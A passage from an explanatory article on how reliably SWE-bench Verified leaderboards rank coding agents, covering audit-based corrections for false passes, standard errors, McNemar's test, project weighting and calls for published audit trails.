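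TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code lost first place because SWE-ABS rejected 21.1% of its passing submissions but only 15.5% of those from live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro. Rejection rates could differ partly because systems do well on different projects. SWE-ABS's tests rejected at least one submission on 35 of the 44 tasks from Sphinx, but on only 9 of the 32 from scikit-learn, so a system that owes more of its score to Sphinx could lose more of it.

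Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, checked whether such differences could be due to chance, using SWE-ABS verdicts for the top 30 systems on the leaderboard in September 2026. SWE-ABS's tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each system's passing submissions, a wider spread than chance would produce, so false passes inflate some systems' scores more than others.

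Even so, the correction doesn't establish which of two neighbouring systems is better. It reversed the order of eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose original scores differed, but when Dong and colleagues removed the same share of passes at random, about eight pairs also reversed. If each of 370 passes has a one-in-six chance of removal, the number removed typically varies by about seven, or 1.4 points, which is more than the 0.2 to 0.4 points that usually separate neighbouring systems.

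The correction was more useful for distinguishing systems with larger differences in performance. It reduced the top group, which the results could not separate from the leader, from 23 of the 30 systems to five.

The eight systems covered by both PROBE and SWE-ABS also give some reason to think the corrections aren't pure noise. If we leave out TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, the two sets of tests rank the other seven in the same order, except that PROBE has EPAM and Warp tied. For instance, both move Warp above ACoder and put TRAE's June entry last. But the sample is small, excludes one system and covers only these submissions, so it doesn't show whether the same order would hold on other tasks.

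### Are the leaders far enough apart to rank?

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that a system might face, so its score would vary if the authors had chosen others. For a score of 78% on 500 tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

*√(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.019,*

or about 1.9 points. A 95% range is roughly 74.4% to 81.6%. At the end of 2025, the top five systems in the SWE-ABS study had scores from 76.4% to 78.8%, and no two neighbours were more than 1.4 points apart.

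Comparing systems on the same tasks is more precise than this suggests, because tasks that both solve or both fail say nothing about which is better. Only the disputed tasks matter. If one system alone solves *b* tasks and the other alone solves *c*, and the two are about equally good, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly

*√(b + c) ÷ 500.*

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed the July 2026 leaderboard in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. The typical gap between neighbouring systems in the top 30 was one task, or 0.2 points. Neighbours typically had different results on 61 of the 500 tasks, which gives the gap a standard error of 1.6 points. The standard error would be about 2.6 points if each system had been tested on a separate set of 500 tasks.

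Liu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which checks whether the disputed tasks (those that only one of the two assistants solved) split more unevenly than coin flips would. With 61 disputed tasks, the split would have to be about 39 to 22, a gap of 3.4 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs came close to significance. The two leaders each solved 396 tasks, although they disagreed on 36.

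By this measure, even TRAE's fall from first to fifth is uncertain. After the SWE-ABS correction, TRAE trailed the new leader by 3.2 points, or 16 tasks. With 61 disputed tasks, the gap would have to be at least 17 tasks to be significant.

Systems are easier to distinguish when their scores are further apart. Of the 435 pairs in the top 30, 194 differed significantly, though only 41 still did after an adjustment for the number of comparisons. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, the test distinguished 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. More tasks would help on SWE-bench Verified too, but the number needed is impractical. Liu and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a gap of 0.2 points would take about 734,000 tasks per system if each system had its own set. Testing both systems on the same tasks would reduce that number.

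The choice of projects adds more uncertainty. Django alone supplies 231 of the 500 tasks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recalculates the scores with every project counting equally and finds that most comparisons within the top ten don't establish which system is better. One of the leaders, live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus, scores 76.8% on this basis, with a range of 69.0% to 83.3%.

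A rank also depends on more than the model. Each entry combines a model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on the leaderboard with nine scaffolds, and its results range from 168 to 317 solved tasks. Liu and colleagues also found five combinations of model and scaffold that teams had submitted more than once, on different dates. The typical range between repeat submissions was 27 tasks, or 5.4 points, which is larger than the gap between first place and eighth.

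### Leaderboards with an audit trail

The audit trail that Ganhotra proposed in November 2026 would also show how much uncertainty remains in a leaderboard's scores. In the article, which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted, Ganhotra asks companies to make the same disclosure for their private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, but didn't disclose what the test contains or how anyone had checked it.

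The argument relies partly on OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI did not publish a verdict for every task, so other researchers can't remove the faulty tasks and recalculate the scores. Companies use the scores to choose products, and Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmarks had become a routine part of selecting a model.

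Publishing an audited score beside the original would be an improvement, but the audited score could seem more precise than it is. For example, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code scores 72.4% after one audit and 62.2% after another. Publishing the added tests and the verdict on each submission would be more useful, because readers could then see where audits disagree and compare systems task by task. SWE-bench already publishes task-by-task results, which made the analysis by Liu and colleagues possible. Its records of what was tested are poorer, since only 61 of the 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions have a single usable label for the model.
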